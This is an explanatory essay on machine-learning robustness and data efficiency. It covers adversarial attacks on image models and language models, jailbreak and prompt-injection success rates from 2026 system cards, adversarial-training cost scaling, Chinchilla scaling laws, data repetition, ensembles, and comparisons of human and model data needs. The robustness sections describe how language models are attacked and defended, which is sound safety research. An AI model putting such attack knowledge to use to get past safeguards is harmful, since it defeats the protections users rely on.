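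The most robust model, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3% and was trained on 142 million carefully selected images. SigLIP2-SO400 has almost exactly as many weights and was trained on 155 times as many images, mostly unselected ones from the web, but was only about as robust. Image selection is a plausible explanation for why DINOv2-G did as well with far fewer images, though the two models were also trained by different methods. A fair test would be to train the same architecture by the same method on selected and unselected images.

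These attacks applied the same kinds of change to every model, and none searched for the version of an image that would fool a particular network. The results therefore describe tolerance of unusual pictures and provide little evidence about robust error. Zimmerli and colleagues list attacks that use the model's gradient as future work. Until someone runs them, the 10.3% for DINOv2-G is best read as a lower bound on its vulnerability.

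Two smaller experiments by Zimmerli and colleagues resemble the findings in Go. In the first, a network trained on images covered with geometric patterns learned to handle patterns with new shapes but not patterns with new colours. In the second, six people sorted patterned images into ten classes. They were right more than 93% of the time even with the strongest pattern, while the best models misclassified about 13% of the images that people classified correctly.

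### Attack and defence costs for language models

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) used attacks tailored to each model to test two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). Most tests were yes-or-no classifications, such as whether an email is spam or a film review is positive, because these make it clear whether an attack succeeded. Each attack added a short string of text to the input. The strongest used the model's gradient to search, separately for each input, for a string that changed the answer.

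Size alone did not reliably protect models from attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On an artificial task of comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

Adversarial training worked much better. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Larger models used adversarial examples more efficiently, needing fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness. But each round took more computation for a larger model, and small models took less total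 computation to defend.

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues asked how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after the defender has spent a given amount on adversarial training. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the results for each model lie close to a straight line, which corresponds to

$$A = c\,D^{\,s},$$

where A is the attacker's computation, D the defender's, s the slope of the line and c a constant for that model. With a slope of 1, a defender who doubled D would force the attacker to double A. All the measured slopes were below 1. If s were 0.5, a value picked here for illustration, doubling D would raise A by only 41%. When both sides double their spending, the attacker succeeds more often.

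Part of the reason may be that adversarial training teaches resistance to particular attacks. The slopes were even lower when the test attack differed from the one used in training. Models of all sizes that were trained against adversarial strings at the end of a text gained little protection against strings at the beginning. When the string came shortly before the end, large models kept most of their robustness, while small models kept much less.

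The trend could reverse because c grows with model size. For the same amount of adversarial training compute, a larger model takes more compute to attack. A defender who keeps moving to larger models therefore moves to higher lines, and the resulting path could have a slope above 1 even if each line has a slope below 1. Howe and colleagues present this as a possibility if the trend continues. Their accounting omits the compute needed to build the larger model, and this omission favours the defender. It also compares a defence that the developer trains once with an attack that must be repeated for every input, so a slope below 1 does not mean that attacking takes little compute overall.

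Adversarial training methods that need less compute might also change the slopes, for example by perturbing a model's internal activity instead of searching for adversarial text. These results are also mostly about classifiers. Howe and colleagues ran one test of whether models refuse harmful requests, and the larger Qwen2.5 models were consistently more robust, probably because they had already been through safety training.

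### A harder problem to define and measure

Chatbots and agents raise difficulties that a spam filter doesn't. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce harmful content despite its training to refuse. A prompt injection diverts a model from its user's request with instructions hidden in material it reads for that user, such as a web page. In *Position*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that research on such attacks is in a worse state than research on image attacks ever was.

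They give three reasons. The first is that attacks and failures are harder to define for language models than for image classifiers. An attack on an image classifier can be limited to changing each pixel by at most 8/255, and it succeeds if the classifier outputs the wrong label. An attacker can send a language model any text, and no formula defines harmful content. Some researchers even try to build models that stay safe when the attacker can retrain them, which would be a meaningless demand on an image classifier.

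Strong attacks are also harder to find. Text changes in whole tokens, so an attacker can't follow a gradient in small steps as PGD does, and when Rando and colleagues wrote, human experts still found better attacks than automated searches did. This also hurts defenders, because adversarial training needs many strong attacks that take little compute to generate.

Finally, results are difficult to check. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but this judge makes mistakes and can be attacked too. Companies change their models without notice, so an experiment may be impossible to repeat a month later. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds that attacks on language models are expensive. Independent researchers broke more than 50 published defences for earlier models, but few could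 afford to do the same for language models, so weak defences may go undetected for longer.

Rando and colleagues recommend that scientific work return to small, formally defined problems. The results in Go complicate this advice, because three defences failed there even though Go has exact rules, an undisputed measure of success and an open-source program. Precise definitions let Tseng and colleagues show that the defences had failed, which is valuable, but the difficulty of defending against attacks remained, and it would probably remain for language models too.

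Rando and colleagues also respond to the objection that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context, whereas a classifier must still label a cat correctly. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. Another objection is that several imperfect safeguards together may be good enough. They accept that combining safeguards protects users but worry that complicated, secret systems are impossible to test properly.

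The best objection is that newer models are measurably harder to attack. Rando and colleagues concede that this may be true on average but argue that worst-case security has barely improved. Developers have since published figures relevant to both claims.

### Measurements from 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on safety tests published with the model in September, compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and tested it with attacks of the same kind.

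| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injections resisted, average per attempt | 96.23% | 99.79% |
| Prompt injections from Gray Swan, at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Jailbreaks for cyberattacks refused | 59% | 91.5% |

The jailbreak figures come from a separate announcement by OpenAI. The benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI systems, consists of 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. The Astra version in that test had safeguards enabled, so the improvement may not come from the model alone.

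The average failure rate in the first row fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. The chance of at least one attack succeeding in 15 attempts fell by a factor of about three. The tests use different attacks, so the factors are not strictly comparable, but they fit the distinction that Rando and colleagues draw between average and worst-case security. Worst-case security has also improved.

The success rate of attacks depends heavily on the number of attempts and the setting. VentureBeat reports prompt-injection results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate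 to 57.1%. If attempts were independent, a rate of 17.8% would reach 79% after only eight of them. The much slower rise suggests that some tasks resist nearly every attempt while others are easy to attack, so a single average greatly understates the risk for the easy ones.

In Go, a defence that beat every known attack lost most of its games to a retrained opponent. Gray Swan's attacks are also known attacks, since they come from competitions held before Astra's release. OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that converse with the model and adjust their strategy to its answers, which is closer to facing a retrained opponent. Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. It did better than earlier models even though OpenAI had kept these attackers out of training. This is the best evidence that Astra's robustness extends beyond the attacks it has seen,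 although an attacker trained from scratch against it would be a stronger test.

These results are good evidence that the field is making progress. They also weaken the claim that defenders can't automate the search for strong attacks, since OpenAI did so and trained on the attacks it found. They do less to answer the complaint about measurement, because OpenAI chose most of the tests, its attackers are internal, and outside researchers can't train new attackers against Astra's weights the way Tseng and colleagues could train new opponents against KataGo.

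## Getting more from a fixed amount of data

Robust training often needs more examples than ordinary training, and developers of language models are running short of text even for ordinary training. Training computation grows about fourfold a year, while web text grows by about 3% a year, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). Researchers have therefore measured how far extra computation can replace extra data.

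### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters (another word for weights), on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the loss as

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is again the entropy of the text. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited training data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

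Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so for a fixed amount of computation, a larger model has to train on less text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase N and D in equal proportion, and that existing models were too large for their training sets. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with the same amount of computation.

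Adding data reduces the loss slowly. Halving the data term takes 2^(1/β) times as many tokens, or about 12 times as many for β = 0.28.

That number depends on a faulty fit. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published plot and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the rounding of β added to the error. The old constants imply that a model should have about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, which matches the ratio used for Chinchilla itself. Data is also more effective under the corrected constants, since halving the data term takes 6.7 times the tokens instead of 12.

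For Chinchilla, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.97, of which 1.82 is irreducible, 0.081 comes from the model's limited size, and 0.075 comes from its limited training data.

### How much data a larger model can save

If a larger model also lowers the loss, a developer could use one to compensate for a shortage of text, but only up to a limit set by the formula.

1. On a fixed budget, 1% more parameters means about 1% fewer tokens. The first change lowers the parameter term by α% of its value, and the second raises the data term by β% of its value. At the best split the two effects cancel, so α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β.
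2. The parameter term is therefore β/α times the data term, or 0.82 times with the original constants.
3. An infinitely large model has no parameter term. The data term can then grow to 1.82 times its old value without raising the total loss.
4. Since the data term is proportional to D^(−β), the number of tokens can shrink by a factor of

$$\Big(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\beta} = 1.82^{\,3.57} \approx 8.5.$$

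The limit does not depend on the budget, so it is the same for small and large developers. It also varies little between fits. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fitted the constants used in the third row below to models with 14 to 600 million parameters.

| Fit | α | β | Data needed to halve the data term | Most data that infinite size can save |
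|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 12 times | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 6.7 times | 7.1 times |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.283 | 0.435 | 4.9 times | 8.5 times |

Dwarkesh rounds the limit to about ten and argues from it that larger models alone cannot become as data-efficient as people.

The calculation is weakest in assuming an infinite model, which is as far as possible from the models used in the fit. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula describes the original runs well but predicts the loss of larger runs less accurately the further it is extrapolated. The practical advice on balancing N and D is more reliable, and it still held when *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the analysis in several ways.

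Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, object to the plus sign between the two terms. If the terms simply add, then cutting the text from 400 million to 100 million tokens should raise the loss equally for every model size. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 to 400 million distinct tokens, and the penalty grew with the size of the model. This makes sense, because a very small model can't use the extra text anyway. Their alternative, called SoftQ, ties the two terms together:

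$$L - E = \Big(A\,N^{-\rho} + B\,U^{-\rho/(1+\alpha)}\Big)^{\alpha/\rho}.$$

U is the number of distinct tokens, and ρ sets how abruptly the bottleneck moves from model size to data. This formula's typical error was 0.006 on the 400-million-token runs, which were left out of the fit, compared with 0.031 for the additive formula. *Skaling* (2026) also found that a law coupling N and D usually predicts better than the additive one, though the improvement was slight in one of its tests of far extrapolation.

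Coupling the terms can make model size an even poorer substitute for data. With ρ = 1, the coupled formula still fits the data of Xu and colleagues better than the additive formula does. If the number of passes through the text is fixed, the four steps above then give a maximum saving of only 2 to 2.25 times for any α between 0 and 1. A smaller ρ gives a larger saving. The figure of 8.5 therefore depends on the choice of formula, and I would not rely on its exact value.

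### Why the exponent is small

One geometric theory of the exponent β treats the inputs as points on a surface whose dimension d is the effective dimension of the data. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) reason that a well-trained model is accurate near its training examples and less so between them. With D examples spread over the surface, the distance from a new input to the nearest example is proportional to D^(−1/d). Halving that distance takes 2^d times as much data, which is 4 times as much in two dimensions and 16,384 times as much in 14.

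If the true function is smooth, the loss falls faster than the distance between examples. When a model interpolates linearly between examples, its error there is proportional to the square of that distance, and its squared-error loss to the fourth power. This gives an exponent of about 4/d. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) first proposed this exponent for the number of parameters. A β of 0.28 would correspond to 14 dimensions, and the corrected 0.366 to 11.

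Experiments support the theory best where the dimension is known. When Bahri and colleagues trained networks to imitate random networks, the measured exponents followed 4/d. The relation was much less clear on standard image datasets. Adding noise to the images changed the exponent a lot, but merging classes into broader ones did not. This fits a theory in which the exponent depends on the inputs and not on the labels.

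Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, replace the unknown dimension with two quantities that anyone can measure in a text:

1. Words far apart are less strongly related than neighbours. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls roughly as n^(−c).
2. In a sample of D tokens, random fluctuations have a size of about D^(−1/2), so a model can detect only correlations stronger than that. Its useful context therefore reaches back about D^(1/(2c)) tokens.
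3. The next token becomes easier to predict as the context grows, and the remaining uncertainty falls roughly as n^(−γ).
4. Putting the useful context into the last step gives a loss that falls as D^(−γ/(2c)).

In TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, c is 0.88 and γ is 0.325. By these figures 3.4 times as much text doubles the useful context, which lowers the loss by 20%. The predicted exponent is 0.185 for TinyStories and 0.141 for a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the losses of small transformers trained on each agree with the predictions. (These exponents describe the whole loss rather than the part above a floor, so they are not directly comparable with β.)

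This is better evidence than a dimension inferred from the exponent, because Cagnetta and colleagues adjusted nothing to fit the learning curves. However, the useful context in their experiments was only a few tens of tokens, and they leave open whether the theory holds for trillions of tokens and very long contexts.

In both theories, the exponent depends mainly on the data. If so, a better training method would usually reduce the amount of data needed by a constant factor, and only a very different kind of learner would have a steeper curve. Cagnetta and colleagues mention convolutional networks as a possible example, because they can learn artificial languages with a simple hierarchical structure from less data than the theory predicts.

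### Choosing the examples

Another way to make error fall faster than a power law is to choose training examples instead of drawing them at random. In the earlier example of a medical cut-off, the learner used only the lowest value among the ill patients, so it could have deleted all the other records without loss. Most random examples are redundant in this way, and increasingly so as the training set grows.

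In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) analyzed data pruning for a linear classifier. Their method trains a rough classifier, ranks the examples by distance from its decision boundary, and keeps only a fraction. The error falls as one over the number of examples if they are chosen at random, but it can fall exponentially in the number kept if they are the hardest ones, those nearest the boundary.

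The fraction kept has to shrink as the pool grows, because with any fixed fraction the curve eventually returns to the old power law. The ranking also has to be very accurate. If the rough classifier's direction is off by 10 degrees, discarding more than 76% of a large pool brings no further benefit, and at 20 degrees the limit is 54%.

The theory also predicts that which examples are best to keep depends on how much data there is. Hard examples are most useful when data is plentiful, but easy ones are better when it is scarce, because a model that hasn't learned the basic patterns will overfit to the exceptions. Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch in a network trained on CIFAR-10.

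Their experiments on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet all showed error falling faster than a power law over part of the range. On ImageNet, the largest of these, most of the ranking methods did poorly, and the best ones allowed them to discard only about 20% of the images without losing accuracy. One of the best methods needed no labels. It grouped the images by their features and treated those far from the centre of their group as hard. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods of this kind fail when they keep 30% of the data or less, which is where the exponential gains should appear.

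Even a perfect ranking would do little for someone with a fixed amount of data. The exponential curve is based on the number of examples kept, but choosing them requires collecting the whole pool first. Selection reduces computation, and it also reduces labeling if the ranking doesn't require labels.

This distinction also helps explain why some results on language models seem to conflict. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that several passes over a small, high-quality set of German texts beat a single pass over a larger, less filtered one, with gains continuing through seven passes. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) concluded that with enough computation, not filtering at all works best, and that large models benefit even from text that looks poor. The first compared its small set with one pass over the larger set, while the second allowed enough training to exhaust the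 data. A developer short of computation should therefore choose the best text, but should discard little if text is the scarcer resource. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) takes the middle position that filters are useful for removing bad text at scale, but a tiny "golden" set is too uniform to train on.

### Repeating the same text

Until about 2023, most large language models saw each text once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured what further passes are worth, using about 400 training runs with up to 8.7 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens in total. They replaced D in the Chinchilla law with an effective amount of data,

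$$D_{\text{eff}} = U + U R^{*}\big(1-e^{-R/R^{*}}\big),$$

where U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15.

Training four times on the same text (R = 3) is equivalent to training once on 3.7 times as much new text, so the repeats are almost as useful as new data. Sixteen passes are equivalent to 10.5 times as much text, and infinitely many to 16 times. In the largest direct comparison, an 8.7-billion-parameter model trained four times on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion. In the same study, adding Python code to the training mix could double the effective amount of data, even for models tested only on ordinary language.

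Under the formula, the loss falls forever, but in practice it eventually rises as the model overfits. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some runs and suggested that better regularisation, which discourages memorising, could prevent it.

### Unlimited computation on 200 million tokens

Kim and colleagues tested that suggestion. They fixed the training data at 200 million tokens of web text and looked for the lowest loss they could reach with unlimited computation. Their baseline was the usual approach of repeating the text and enlarging the model, and they tuned the number of passes. The baseline stopped improving early, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

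The first remedy was much stronger weight decay, the penalty on large weights. Developers commonly set it to 0.1 out of habit, but the best value for the largest models was about 30 times higher. With that change, the loss fell steadily as the models grew, and extrapolating the trend gives a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model.

The second was to train several models on the same text and average their outputs. The models in this ensemble differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the text, whereas the voting methods in robust learning theory train each model on a different subsample of the data. Three models of 300 million parameters already beat the limit of 3.43 for a single model of any size. Kim and colleagues also found that each ensemble member should overfit a little, which means training with half the weight decay and for about twice as many passes as a good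 single model. They cite a theory that a single network tends to learn only some of the useful features, and that separately trained networks learn different ones.

They then estimated how much text the baseline would need to match each recipe.

| Recipe | Lowest loss, partly extrapolated | Data saved at that loss | Data saved by the best model actually trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition and larger models | 3.75 | – | – |
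| The same with strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 times | 2.09 times |
| Ensembles of such models | 3.17 | 5.17 times | 3.75 times |

The last column is the safer one. Its 3.75 comes from five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, and all five have to run to produce each token. Distillation avoids most of that computation. Kim and colleagues used eight 300-million-parameter models to jointly generate new text, then trained one new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original data. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best single model trained directly and 3.32 for the ensemble, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. More surprisingly, a model trained partly on text from a single model of its own size also outperformed the model that wrote the text.

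In a more practical test, they continued training Llama 3.2, an existing 3-billion-parameter model, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, slightly above the 39.2% of a model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. They count this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. But the model trained on the full set used the original settings, and a smaller batch size alone raised the average on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. Retuning the full-data model would probably reduce the gain.

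### What a constant gain means

Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve to each recipe. Suppose the old recipe has loss E + A₁/D^α and the new one E + A₂/D^α, with the same floor and the same exponent. (Here A₁ and A₂ play the role of B in the Chinchilla law.) To match the new recipe at D tokens, the old one needs D′ tokens, where

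$$\frac{A_1}{D'^{\,\alpha}}=\frac{A_2}{D^{\alpha}}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{D'}{D}=\Big(\frac{A_1}{A_2}\Big)^{1/\alpha}.$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on D, so the new recipe reduces the data needed by the same factor at every scale. The paper prints the formula as (A₂/A₁)^(1/α), which is the reciprocal of this factor and gives the fraction of the old recipe's data that the new one needs.

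The fitted exponents are 0.23 to 0.24, and the floors are 1.89 to 1.96. With a floor of 1.92, the best recipe lowers the excess loss at 200 million tokens from 1.83 to 1.25, or by about a third. Raising the ratio of these two excess losses to the power 1/0.235 gives a factor of about five in data.

It is much less certain that the gain stays constant. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, over 9,000 times the largest amount in these experiments. Extended that far, the two curves differ by only about 0.04, less than the 0.07 spread between the fitted floors. A small real difference in floors could therefore wipe out the gain or greatly enlarge it. Another reason for caution is that Xu and colleagues, using text from the same web collection, fitted a curve for infinitely large models with a floor of 0.31. At 15 trillion tokens, that curve predicts a loss of about 1.0, while the comparable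 curve of Kim and colleagues predicts about 2.0.

### Masked inputs and the declining value of repetition

Xu and colleagues looked for ways to improve data efficiency beyond strong weight decay. They started from reports that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly masked tokens, make better use of scarce text than ordinary language models. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a diffusion model with 257 million parameters had a loss of 3.60, compared with 3.88 for the ordinary model. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42, so most of the reported advantage had come from regularising the ordinary model too weakly.

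Masking still helped a little as an addition. In their method, an ordinary model predicts the next token twice, once from the intact text and once from a copy with random tokens masked, and training lowers a weighted sum of the two losses. The masked copy makes it harder for the model to rely on accidental details of a passage. The improvement in loss grew from 0.006 for the smallest model to 0.03 for the largest, and they estimate that the method is worth about 1.3 times as much text. They also report that accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rose from 45% to 55%, but the steady improvement in loss is better evidence because guessing on BoolQ gives 50%.

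Qin and colleagues returned to the value of repeated text and found that R* is not a constant. Their law covers both the usual case, in which computation is the limit, and the case Kim and colleagues studied, in which data are:

$$L = E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{(D+\eta D')^{\beta}}.$$

D is the amount of fresh text, and D′ is the amount of text derived from it by repetition or paraphrase. The factor η is the value of a derived token relative to a fresh one. It starts near 1 and falls as D′ grows, so the derived text is never worth more than R* times as much as the fresh text. With no derived text, the formula reduces to the Chinchilla law. With unlimited derived text, it gives the lowest loss achievable with a fixed collection.

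In their fit, R* falls both with the size of the model and with the number of fresh tokens per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, repetition can add about four times the original text for a model with 600 million parameters. Extrapolated to Chinchilla's 70 billion, the same formula gives only about 0.6 times. Paraphrases were better than repetition for the smallest models and lost their value even faster. (A separate language model wrote them, so they may also have brought in knowledge from outside the fixed collection.)

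The extrapolation is shaky. When Qin and colleagues fitted their law to models of 14 and 30 million parameters and used it to predict the loss of models with 60 to 600 million, the typical error was about 8% of the loss, which is larger than many of the differences in question. The direction of the trend is still plausible, and it is discouraging for large developers because the models that most need extra data would gain the least from repeating what they have.

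### The distance to frontier models

| Study | Largest single model | Distinct training text | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 8.7 billion parameters | up to 178 billion tokens in the comparison above | Four passes are almost as good as new text |
| Kim and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 0.2–1.6 billion | 3.75 times less data measured, 5.17 extrapolated |
| Xu and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 0.1–0.4 billion | A further 1.3 times from masking |
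| Qin and colleagues | 0.6 billion | up to 30 billion | Repetition is worth less for larger models |

Dwarkesh estimates that current frontier models have roughly 5 trillion parameters and are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. These experiments are all much smaller, so the gains are unproven at frontier scale.

The largest models of Kim and colleagues also had seven parameters for every token of text, about 140 times Chinchilla's ratio. To match that ratio with Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, a developer would have to train an ensemble of several models with about 105 trillion parameters each.

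## How much data people and models need

At small scale, the best training recipes cut the amount of text needed by a factor of about four. Language models seem to need many thousands of times as much data as people do, so a gain of that size would barely narrow the gap. But the size of the gap depends on what one counts, and fairer comparisons make it somewhat smaller.

### Counting words and tokens

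Dwarkesh assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day, this gives 210 million words in 18 years, close to the essay's figure of 200 million tokens. (At three quarters of a word per token, 210 million words would be 280 million tokens.) Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which Dwarkesh puts at close to a million times as much.

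Young children make the contrast sharper. Toddlers start to speak in understandable sentences after 10 to 30 million words, according to Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford University whom Wilkins (2026), in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, quotes. The choice of person and model changes the ratio a lot:

| Language a person has taken in | Training data of the model | Ratio |
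|---|---|---|
| 200 million tokens, by adulthood | 10 trillion tokens | 50,000 |
| 200 million tokens, by adulthood | 100 trillion | 500,000 |
| 200 million tokens, by adulthood | 300 trillion | 1.5 million |
| 100 million words, by age 13 | 15 trillion (Llama 3) | about 110,000 |
| 10–30 million words, as a toddler | 15 trillion (Llama 3) | 375,000–1.1 million |

None of these ratios measures data efficiency, because the two learners don't end up with the same abilities. The adult speaks one or two languages and knows one profession, while the model can write in dozens of languages, program, and answer questions about law and medicine. Many of the model's training tokens went into that breadth.

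Frank comes closer to a like-for-like comparison when he says that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, would be "a nonsense generator" if trained on 30 million words. This is an expert's judgement, not a new result. Wilkins's August 2026 article retells interviews from an MIT Technology Review feature and is not based on a single study.

### Evolution and the genome

Dwarkesh Patel disputes the idea that hundreds of millions of years of evolution may make a newborn's brain more like a pretrained model than a random network. He argues that the genome is too small to contain anything like the weights of a trained frontier model. It has about three billion base pairs, which at two bits each come to 750 megabytes. A model with 5 trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 10 terabytes, or about 13,000 times as much.

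A short rule can replace many examples if it fits the data, as the rounding step did in one of Schmidt and colleagues' artificial models. Dwarkesh accepts a version of this point. He suggests that evolution found good settings and loss functions for the brain, which then does the equivalent of training its weights within a lifetime.

Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model on 160 million tokens of changing grid patterns, which contained no language and were generated by a program from simple random rules. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one that started from random weights, and it did better than one first trained on ten times as many tokens of web text. So a very short program can provide some preparation for language. The gain is tiny compared with a factor of 50,000, and nobody knows how much better evolution's preparation is.

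Dwarkesh also replies that even after pretraining, models need a lot of data for each new skill. I find this harder to answer than his reply about the genome. An educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language, but AI companies pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes. A common reinforcement-learning method has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

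### Sight, and people born without it

Words are a small part of what a child takes in. In 2024 the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has received 1.15 petabytes through the optic nerves, 57 times as much as a training set of 10 trillion tokens. He assumed that each nerve fibre carries 10 bytes per second, but measurements on guinea pigs by Koch and colleagues (2006) suggest about 10 *bits* per second. With that correction, and allowing for the overlap between the two eyes, a 12-year-old has received about 300 terabytes, still almost four times the storage size of a 40-trillion-token training set.

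Dwarkesh's own figure for all the senses is tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which is at least several hundred times lower. There is no agreed way to convert a second of vision into tokens, so a child gets either far more data than a language model or far less, depending on the conversion.

People born blind provide better evidence than either estimate. They probably miss most of the sensory data that sighted people receive, yet they are just as intelligent, so the volume of sensory data can't explain why people learn language from so few words. Dwarkesh adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens, but he doesn't estimate how much signed language they see, which is also linguistic input.

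A small amount of sensory data might still matter if it is the right kind. A blind child who hears "cup" while holding one can link the word directly to the object, whereas a text-only model has to work out the meaning from other words. In 2024, researchers trained a simple model to match words to images using 61 hours of video and sound from a camera on one child's head, as Scientific American reported. Its success shows that word meanings can be learned this way without built-in assumptions about language. Using images to improve a model's language has proved difficult, however. The BabyLM Challenge, which limits contestants to child-sized amounts of text, opened a track for models that also learn from images, and in 2024 no entry beat the organisers' baselines, according to Hu and colleagues.

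### Trained adults and untrained networks

A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Dwarkesh argues that even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience, that is three to four orders of magnitude less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed for self-driving cars.

The arithmetic only partly supports this. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles autonomously, which at 30 miles an hour is 6.7 million hours, or about 70 times the teenager's total. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software, which at the same speed is 330 million hours, or about 3,600 times the total. Both ratios are inexact because they count miles driven rather than miles used for training, and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. The network also has to fit in the car. Tesla's current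 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each, while the brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses. Under the usual scaling laws, a model that small needs more data than a larger one to reach the same error.

Earlier experience also explains much of why people learn new video games so quickly. Dubey and colleagues (2018) redrew a simple platform game so that players couldn't recognise objects such as ladders, keys and monsters. When they hid the main visual cues together, the time people needed to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. A learning program, tested on a smaller game, did about as well without most of these cues as with them, because it had never relied on them.

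Programs that start from nothing can learn some games faster than people. EfficientZero V2 learns a model of the game it is playing and uses it to plan ahead, so it learns more from each real move. After the equivalent of two hours' play, it beat the human reference score on 15 of 26 Atari games. Most of its big wins came in games that require quick reactions and give frequent rewards. In Private Eye, where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring, it got 100 points, compared with about 70,000 for people.

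These results undermine the most extreme comparisons, those between an experienced adult and a randomly initialized network. They don't establish that people and networks would learn equally well from equal experience. No one has yet given a general learning algorithm 16 years' worth of varied experience and then taught it to drive in 20 hours.

### Training on a child's share of language

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, removes the difference in the amount of text that people and models learn from. Contestants may use at most 10 million words in one main track and 100 million in the other (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, 2026). They may go through the text up to ten times, with unlimited computation (*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, 2026). A model in the larger track can therefore process up to a billion words,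 counting repeats.

Warstadt and colleagues reported in 2023 that the winning models in the first round scored higher on the challenge's tests than models trained on trillions of words. Those tests emphasize grammar, for example by checking whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. As many words as a child encounters are evidently enough for a model to learn much of English grammar, but not enough for it to gain the knowledge and range of a frontier model, which a child also lacks.

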